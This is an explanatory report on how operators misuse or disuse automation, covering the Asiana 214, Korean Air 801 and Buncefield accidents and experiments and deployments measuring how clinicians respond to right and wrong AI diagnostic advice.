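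## What part did misuse, disuse and abuse play in aircraft and process-plant accidents?

Decisions by designers, managers or regulators contributed to the accidents at San Francisco in 2013, Guam in 1997 and the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, usually alongside operators' failure to check something. Misuse by operators is clearest at San Francisco, where pilots relied on an automatic system to control their airspeed when it was no longer doing so. The Guam accident involved something close to disuse, because the US aviation regulator had inhibited a system that warns when aircraft are flying too low. At Buncefield, staff depended on a tank gauge that had been sticking about once a week. None of these systems used AI.

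### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not holding the speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying it was still training on the 777 and had never landed a real one by eye without a glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. An instructor sat beside him and a third pilot observed. The autothrottle was supposed to maintain the plane's speed by adjusting engine thrust.

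The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the autothrottle stopped controlling airspeed. The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster. Instead the aircraft began to climb, because he had recently set a higher target altitude in case he had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.

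The cockpit display showed the change of mode for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. They could also have seen the airspeed and that the levers were at idle. At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots and was still dropping, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point. They tried to do so only below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

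In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports how two NTSB investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, explained the findings. The instructor did not notice the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the captain for at least 24. During that time they were asking for clearance to land, running through a checklist and trying to slow the descent. This is much like the 1993 flight simulation, in which people with manual work to do stopped watching an automated monitor. Cox writes in his own article that the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. At that average rate of nearly a knot a second, the plane would have lost about 15 knots in 17 seconds.

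The captain also had a specific reason to think the speed was safe. The autothrottle had a "wake-up" feature that added thrust if the aircraft became too slow, and he had seen it work in a simulator. But according to Informa Markets, a trade publisher, the feature worked if the autothrottle was fully disconnected, but not if it was connected and in HOLD.

Accounts differ on whether anyone had told the captain about this exception. Informa Markets states that neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned it. But according to Rosenkrans, an Asiana ground instructor said he had warned a group of students that included the captain. The instructor called the exception an "anomaly" and wanted a more explicit warning in Boeing's manual. Cox said Asiana neither changed its own manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

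Other decisions made before the flight also mattered. Asiana encouraged full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. The aircraft's low-speed alert was meant for cruising, not landing. If both flight directors, which show pilots how to steer, had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. By Asiana's informal practice, the instructor should have turned both off and then turned his own back on, but he never had both off together.

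Lee and See's description of misuse fits this accident very well, because the captain inadvertently violated an assumption the wake-up feature depended on. The crew also over-relied by the expected-value test, since glancing at the airspeed takes almost no effort and missing a fall in speed so close to the ground can be fatal. Cox points out that the autothrottle worked exactly as its designers intended, so a more reliable one would not have saved the aircraft, although the word "misuse" suggests to many people a machine that fails while nobody is watching.

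### Korean Air 801: a warning system that had been inhibited

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, crashed into Nimitz Hill on Guam on 6 August 1997, about three miles short of the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people aboard. The airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. They had to stay above 2,000 feet until they passed a radio marker and above 1,440 feet until they passed a beacon, and could then go down to 560 feet.

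According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the captain was flying on autopilot and twice had the first officer set the next altitude too early. The autopilot followed these settings, taking the aircraft below 2,000 feet nearly two miles before the marker and below 1,440 feet about two miles before the beacon.

Rain hid the airport, but the crew's instruments showed their altitude and distance from the beacon, and never indicated that they had passed the beacon. The captain had expected to land by eye. A month earlier he had flown a routine instrument approach there in good visibility, and a company video said that Guam's weather allowed visual approaches for most of the year. He therefore gave only a short briefing on the instrument approach. He also said during the flight that he was sleepy. The first officer and flight engineer did not effectively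 cross-check his actions.

A minimum safe altitude warning system on the ground could have provided another check. The system alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had intentionally inhibited it at Guam. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, attributes this to reliability concerns. The NTSB named the crew's failures as the probable cause and listed the inhibition and the FAA's failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors.

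Inhibiting the system resembles disuse, but Parasuraman and Riley use that term for neglect by operators. Here the FAA, which was responsible for the system, made the decision, rather than a controller tired of its alerts. That makes it partly abuse, but abuse normally means automating a function without enough thought for the people involved, and the FAA had removed automation. The four terms classify cases by both who acts and what they do, and here an organisation in a manager's role made the kind of error usually attributed to operators.

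The term "disuse" assumes that the system would have helped. An alert would have had to come early enough for a controller to notice it and radio the crew, and for the crew to climb. The FAA may also have had good reason to distrust the system, but an unreliable warning system needs repair or a better threshold. The NTSB criticized the FAA's management of the system as well as its decision to inhibit it.

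"Misuse" describes the crew's behaviour less well. The captain lost track of where he was and gave the autopilot the wrong altitudes, and he might have made the same mistake flying by hand. The crew did not accept bad advice from the autopilot or wait for it to correct them. His colleagues' lapse was mainly in checking him rather than in checking the autopilot.

### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and the alarms that depended on it

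The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* gives the official explanation of the explosion at an oil depot north of London. (The Competent Authority consists of the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major-hazard sites in England and Wales.) On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the level on a control-room screen, and three alarms were set to sound at successively higher readings.

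At 3:05 a.m., the reading stopped rising although the tank was still filling. The alarms used the same reading, so they could not sound, much as the position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* could not reveal the GPS fault. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the pipeline and sounded a final alarm, but it was not working. Petrol began to spill from the top of the tank at 5:37. Soon after 6:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the adjacent industrial area was fairly quiet.

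The supervisors could have noticed the flat reading only if they looked for it. Their one screen could show the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. A flat reading would also look normal for a tank that was not being filled, and there is evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. They had no display of the flow in that pipeline, and nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. If all the petrol from the pipeline went into Tank 912 and none left it, between 1.4 and 2.3 million litres entered the tank after the gauge stuck.

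The supervisors habitually "worked to alarms", waiting for an alarm instead of following the level as it rose. That is misuse by the process test, and the overflow was an omission error. Yet they did not trust the system much. They had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one of them had asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Like the bank analyst Zuboff interviewed, they relied on the system anyway because they could not do the job without it.

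The supervisors had good reason to distrust the gauge on Tank 912, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. They sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, notes that it stuck again after each visit, and that nobody seems to have considered replacing the part that drove it. The supervisors did not record the faults in the site's defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they occurred.

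The high-level switch had a different weakness. Staff tested it with a lever, which then had to be padlocked in its working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to Motherwell or to the company that ran the site. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. As a result, the switch no longer worked after the periodic test.

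According to the Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge and the inoperable switch each made the site more dependent on the other. Managers had not examined the two together. They had also left supervisors without proper procedures for filling tanks, although the site was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours a week. Managers were not solely responsible for the hours, because the supervisors had resisted hiring another colleague, which would have reduced their overtime pay.

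Abuse better describes the control room as a whole, since managers gave people a monitoring job without the information or time to do it well. It fits the padlock less easily. The switch was badly designed for the people who had to test it, which is a kind of abuse, but it failed because three companies did not pass on or ask for a basic fact. More attentive supervisors might have caught the stuck gauge, but watching the screen more closely would not have revealed the unsecured lever.

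### Operators' misuse or an organisation's abuse?

An honest description of these accidents can focus on what operators failed to check or on what designers or managers had done to make that failure likely. The choice affects what investigators ask people to change. Some of the remedies below come from the official reports, while others are what each description would suggest.

| Accident | Remedies if the fault lies with operators | Remedies if the fault lies with designers or managers |
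|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | Teach pilots the autothrottle's modes, give them more manual flying and enforce spoken callouts | Make the modes easier to understand and design a low-speed alert suited to landing |
| Korean Air 801 | Brief the instrument approach fully and cross-check the captain | Keep the ground-based warning system working and manage it properly |
| Buncefield | Follow the tank level instead of waiting for alarms, and log every fault | Act on repeated faults, staff the control room adequately and add an alarm for a reading that should be rising but is not |

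After the Asiana accident, the NTSB sent the FAA 15 recommendations. Seven concerned flight automation, five about training and two about design. The emphasis on training is a little surprising, because Bramble said that overreliance is difficult to eliminate through practice and training. But training can correct a false belief, even if it cannot increase how much a busy pilot can attend to. A pilot who knows that HOLD gives no low-speed protection has a reason to check the airspeed. The NTSB also wanted Boeing's training to demonstrate when the protection does not work. This is sensible because operators in the process-control experiments learned more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one.

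Investigating bodies also have conventions about which causes come first. In the Asiana case, the NTSB put the crew's actions under "probable cause" and listed the complexity of the automation, inadequate documentation and training only as contributing factors. For the *Royal Majesty*, it had included the company's training and the bridge system's design in the probable cause. The Competent Authority treated the stuck gauge and inoperable switch at Buncefield as technical causes and looked for the "root causes" in management. The HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge said they had taken a "more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety", attributing complacency to the companies rather than to control-room staff.

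The organisations involved have an interest in how an accident is explained. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. The airline wanted a different design. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing strongly disputed that the complexity of its systems had contributed to the crash, according to *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014).

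One way to choose between the descriptions is to ask whether other people in the same job would probably have made the same mistake. If so, the cause is more likely to lie in the training or the design. At Buncefield, the supervisors generally relied on the alarms, so replacing the man on duty would have changed little. Other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their understanding of the autothrottle. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months.

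The crew of flight 214 still bear some responsibility. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, did not think they were incompetent. In remarks reported by AOPA, a pilots' association, he suggested that the captain's training may have misled him about what the aircraft would do. That would explain why the captain expected the autothrottle to protect him, but not why three pilots continued below 500 feet when the descent was plainly too fast. They could see that without understanding HOLD.

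### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft limits

Airbus and Boeing, the two main makers of airliners, have long disagreed about how much a design should protect pilots from their own mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares their philosophies. Airbus sets "hard" limits, which prevent pilots from making control inputs that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control, while Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits.

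Whether a hard limit is the better choice depends partly on how often pilots who try to exceed it have a good reason, and on how much harm comes from stopping a pilot who is right or allowing one who is wrong. Kahn and colleagues do not estimate either. They conclude that neither philosophy is inherently better, that both manufacturers have good safety records, and that problems tend to arise when a manufacturer departs from its own philosophy or fails to explain a change to pilots.

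Kahn and colleagues' main example for Boeing is the 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to help prevent stalls, but had not explained it well to pilots. When it activated by mistake, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. Kahn and colleagues discuss this under automation bias, which seems the wrong label because the pilots were not accepting the software's output in place of other evidence. Boeing had automated a function without enough regard for how pilots would respond, which is much closer to abuse.

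Kahn and colleagues' Airbus example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft despite a stall warning. They blame both human error and a flurry of alerts that made it very hard to understand what was happening. They also mention a concern that Airbus's protections had left pilots with too little practice.

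Too many alerts at once cause a different problem from false alarms. Even if every alert is true and an operator is willing to respond to all of them, the operator may not be able to find the one that matters in time. Calling this disuse would be misleading, because the crew had not decided to ignore the stall warning. A more accurate alarm might not have helped. The designer has to decide which alerts to hold back, or how to make the most urgent one stand out.

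The Asiana accident illustrates a further risk, that pilots may carry habits from one design to another. The captain had previously flown the Airbus A320, on which he did not adjust the trim by hand. (Trim relieves the force a pilot needs to hold the controls.) On the 777 he never trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot, so he was already pulling back with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed. As the aircraft slowed, the force rose by only a few pounds, an increase that was easy to miss. Bramble thought the habit might have come from the Airbus. If so, it supports Kahn and colleagues' argument for consistency, though a single accident is weak evidence.

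### What accident reports cannot show

Accident investigators start from accidents, so they see the cases where relying on automation ended badly, but rarely those where people relied on it just as much and nothing happened. Boeing 777s had flown with automatic throttles for 18 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). Nobody knows on how many landings in that time the pilots paid as little attention to their speed as the crew of flight 214 did, while the autothrottle was still controlling it.

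Without that number, accident reports cannot show how common overreliance is, or whether it makes accidents more likely. Suppose 10 million landings include ten accidents, and investigators correctly find overreliance in five of the accidents. The ten reports would be the same in both of these situations.

| | Landings with overreliance | Landings without it | Accidents in each group | Risk with overreliance |
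|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance is rare | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 5 and 5 | 99 times as high |
| Overreliance is common | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 and 5 | The same |

Reading the ten reports more carefully would not distinguish a situation where overreliance is unusual and very dangerous from one where pilots over-rely on half of all landings and are no more likely to crash when they do. To tell them apart, researchers would have to sample ordinary flights and measure the pilots' monitoring against a stated standard.

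Buncefield is a partial exception, because the investigators counted earlier failures of the gauge. It had stuck repeatedly in a little over three months without causing a disaster. The supervisors may have come to regard a stuck gauge as a nuisance, and their judgment would have looked fairly ordinary in November, even if it looks reckless after the explosion. But the count covers only the gauge's failures, not how often the supervisors waited for an alarm while the gauge was working.

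Knowing the outcome also makes the important evidence look more obvious than it was. An investigator knows that the flat line for Tank 912 mattered, but the supervisor had several tanks to follow and other duties. When the Asiana crew reached 500 feet, their airspeed was exactly right and the plane was only slightly too high, but there were also two signs that something was wrong. A fair account of what operators should have noticed must include the reassuring evidence as well as the warnings.

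Interviews can help show what operators believed, so that investigators don't have to infer reliance from the outcome alone. The Asiana captain, for example, told investigators what he thought the autothrottle would do. But people's memories of an emergency can be wrong, as when pilots in the simulated engine-fire experiment falsely remembered signs that confirmed the fire. A pilot facing blame may also find it easier to say that he trusted the machine than that he forgot to look.

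Investigators can still recommend a change before they have statistics. One accident is enough to show that HOLD can leave a pilot without the protection he expects, and explaining that in a manual costs little. How often the problem occurs matters more when a remedy is expensive or could cause the opposite error. A new low-speed alert for landing might prevent another crash like Asiana's, but if it often sounded during safe approaches, pilots would learn to disregard it. When the FAA set up a working group on such alerts after the accident, it therefore asked the group to review cost and recent experience across the fleet as well as safety.

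## How do clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, even after training in how to evaluate it. They also ignore correct advice. In an experiment with 223 dermatologists, those who had made a wrong diagnosis kept it nine times out of ten when the AI had the right one. Radiologists already use AI to screen real patients for breast cancer, and it seems to help them find more cancers than it leads them to miss.

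### Wrong and missing marks on mammograms

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues tested computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers with the software found only 21% of the cancers it left unmarked, compared with 46% for readers without it, and the extra misses are omission errors.

A recent experiment produced a similar result with AI software two decades newer than Alberdi's. Sánchez describes how Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service as they interpreted 60 screening examinations with and without AI marks. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the marks were wrong. The experiment was small and contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

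To study the effect of wrong suggestions, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
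|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages are not rates for clinical practice. The researchers simulated the AI, and the readings affected no patients. They first built up the radiologists' confidence with ten correct suggestions, then made 30% of the later ones wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. A wrong rating also does not always change a patient's care, since two neighbouring categories can both lead to a biopsy.

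The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice either. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones would have taken away about 40.

The share of wrong suggestions also affects overall accuracy. When 30% of the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly. If only 5% had been wrong, and the radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, they would have rated about 77% correctly. But they might have responded differently, because people tend to check less when errors are rare.

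Clinicians may be no more easily misled by AI than by colleagues. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations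 for three of the six cases.

Three graders, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

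Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each flawed one. Physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted it. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger.

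Wrong AI advice still affected these physicians after 20 hours of training. Every physician had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, gives an enrolment of 50, but the results cover 44.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

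The traffic light could show physicians which recommendations to doubt, much like the confidence display that helped pilots judge an icing aid. But its ratings came from three other language models, which may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted but share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

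Right advice does not always help physicians either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

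The two trials are more compatible than they seem. Goh's physicians had to get useful advice out of the model themselves, while Qazi's received finished recommendations, but neither group could easily tell whether a fluent answer was right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance when patient information arrived step by step, so Goh's result may not apply to every way of using a model.

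Developers have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with more capable models. This should affect how often clinicians receive wrong advice more than how they respond to it, because the errors in Qazi's trial were introduced deliberately.

### Nurses who accepted advice and dermatologists who did not

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short written cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and a recommendation from a language model, and the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right.

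The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the right ones (112 of 680). These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections, but leaving them out changes little. The clinicians decided correctly in 66% of cases. Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48% of cases and rejecting every one in 52%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

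After adjustment, trust in wrong recommendations was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than trust in right ones. Participants rejected many more of the wrong recommendations, and people who rejected a recommendation presumably also gave it a low rating. That alone would lower the average for wrong recommendations, even if everyone who accepted one trusted it completely, so the difference doesn't show that participants accepted advice they distrusted. Choudhury and colleagues say that the results do not establish that individual participants recognised an error before accepting the advice.

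The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. Most were nurses, and the researchers did not intend to test whether they could diagnose the cases on their own. Experienced family doctors might reject more of the wrong advice.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found almost the opposite behaviour. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists decided first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers had made this advice right in some cases and wrong in others.

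Küper and colleagues used two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues to report how dermatologists responded to right and wrong AI advice. When the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) and gave it up in the other 82.

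After seeing the advice, the dermatologists corrected 139 wrong diagnoses and changed 82 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 57, or about 1% of 5,352 decisions. This matches the improvement in accuracy that Küper and colleagues report. If the dermatologists had followed the AI in all these disagreements, they would have corrected 1,384 diagnoses and made 569 wrong, an improvement of about 15 percentage points. By the outcome test, disuse therefore reduced their accuracy far more than misuse did.

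These dermatologists switched slightly more often when the AI's advice was wrong (14.4%) than when it was right (10.0%), so their high self-reliance is not evidence of good judgment. On a separate measure of how strongly they used the advice, they relied very slightly more on right advice. Their accuracy improved mainly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, not because they knew when to follow it.

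Surveys suggest that many dermatologists are reluctant to trust AI. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 24.6% of Australian dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, and 39.4% were unwilling. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if AI called an apparently benign lesion malignant. If they suspected cancer and AI called the lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to take a biopsy. This difference is reasonable because an unnecessary biopsy usually does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

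### Do the cancers found outnumber the cancers missed?

Studies of deployed systems can compare the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice at the error rates clinicians face in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use viewing software with AI. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

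The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. It also acted as a safety net when a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The software then showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in that group. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The other 337 recalled women were not diagnosed with cancer, although the overall recall rate was no higher with AI. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up of those women could show how many rejections were mistakes.

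The "normal" tags could cause omission errors. When at least one radiologist used the AI software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 women whose examinations the AI considered normal. When neither radiologist used it, they found 25 among 107,164 such women. At the second rate, they would have found about 36 in the first group, so the tags may have led them to miss about 16. They also spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, though the normal ones were probably easier to read.

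This estimate is rough because the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI. But even if the tags caused the whole shortfall, 16 missed cancers are far fewer than 204 found. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and those rates already include the effect of any misses the tags caused.

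Stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds are more relevant to overreliance, because they should become more common if radiologists overlook what the AI has not marked. They occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

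An alert can also help doctors who don't specialize in reading images. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. The doctors first judged each X-ray alone, then saw an AI system's output and said whether they would order a CT scan. In subtle cases of pneumothorax, they initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the AI's mark, they ordered a scan in 211 of those 339 instances (62%).

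Cırıl and colleagues used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so they measured the benefit of right advice but not the harm from wrong advice. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because the share of doctors who wanted a scan rose by 5.7 percentage points even on X-rays with no pneumothorax, where the AI had marked nothing. Some of that rise may be due to the different wording of the two questions, and in 30% of the pairs of answers, the two answers contradicted each other.

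There is less evidence on language models in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare consultations with specialists. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors with the chatbot from those of doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy its assessments wholesale, since copying should have made the notes differ. The trial doesn't show how the doctors reacted when the chatbot was wrong.

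### When is it right to override an alert?

A clinician who overrides a sepsis or medication alert may be ignoring useful advice or correcting a false alarm, and it is hard to tell which. For example, hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

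These figures imply that about 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis. The chance of sepsis was 12% when there was an alert and about 5.4% when there wasn't. An alert should therefore have made a clinician somewhat more concerned, but its absence gave hardly any reassurance. A clinician who waited for an alert would have missed two-thirds of cases.

Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the alerts but not how clinicians responded to them. Even a record of overrides would not be enough to identify disuse. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are true and clinicians override 88. They may have overridden only the 88 false alerts, or they may have overridden alerts at random and dismissed about 11 of the 12 true ones.

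Whether an override is justified also depends on what the clinician decides not to do. As with plant alarms, frequent false alerts rarely justify skipping a quick look at the patient, but they may justify not starting treatment on the alert alone. A doctor who examines the patient, finds another explanation and declines to treat has overridden the alert for a good reason, but one who dismisses it without reading it has not, even if the alert turns out to be false.

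The same distinction applies to medication warnings. A doctor who already monitors a patient's blood for the effects of a drug interaction may override a warning about it. Another may click past an allergy warning out of habit and cause the reaction it was meant to prevent. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to know whether the warning applied to the patient, what the doctor knew, and what the alternatives were.

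Sánchez advises against using override rates alone to judge performance. A rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept all advice uncritically or that the system is very accurate, and a high rate may reflect alert fatigue rather than vigilance. Recording the reason for each override would make the rates easier to interpret.

### Why do the results differ so much?

How clinicians respond to AI advice depends partly on what accepting it commits them to. They accepted it most readily when it came with the case, or when accepting it only meant taking another look.

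| Experiment or deployment | When the advice came | What accepting it meant | How often clinicians accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | With the case | Agreeing with a recommendation | 84% of right advice, 50% of wrong advice |
| Küper and colleagues | After the clinician's own diagnosis | Reversing that diagnosis | 10% of right advice, 14% of wrong advice |
| Eisemann and colleagues | After the clinician's own reading | Treating the examination as suspicious, so that colleagues discuss it | 48% of alerts |
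| Cırıl and colleagues | After the clinician's own reading | Ordering a scan | 62% of right alerts in subtle cases the doctor had missed |

Timing probably matters, as it did in Dzindolet's photograph experiments, because a clinician who has already made a diagnosis has a position to defend. But timing alone cannot explain why emergency doctors accepted 62% of the alerts while dermatologists accepted only 10% of the right advice, since both groups had judged the image first. An emergency doctor could order a scan and leave the question open, whereas a dermatologist had to replace one final answer with another.

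How easily a clinician can check the advice also depends on the task. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot within seconds, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this. Even with images, some clinicians defer to the AI instead of looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a mammogram's rating gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had alerted them to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

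The same behaviour can help or harm depending on the AI's error rate. Küper's dermatologists gained slightly from the advice because the AI was right in 71% of the disagreements where one side was right. If it had been right in only half of them, and the dermatologists had switched just as often, they would have corrected about 98 wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 141 correct ones. High error rates like those in Qazi's and Choudhury's experiments therefore make AI advice look more harmful overall than advice from a good system would be. They may also make clinicians warier than they would be at work, especially when participants learn after each case that the advice was wrong, as Choudhury's did.

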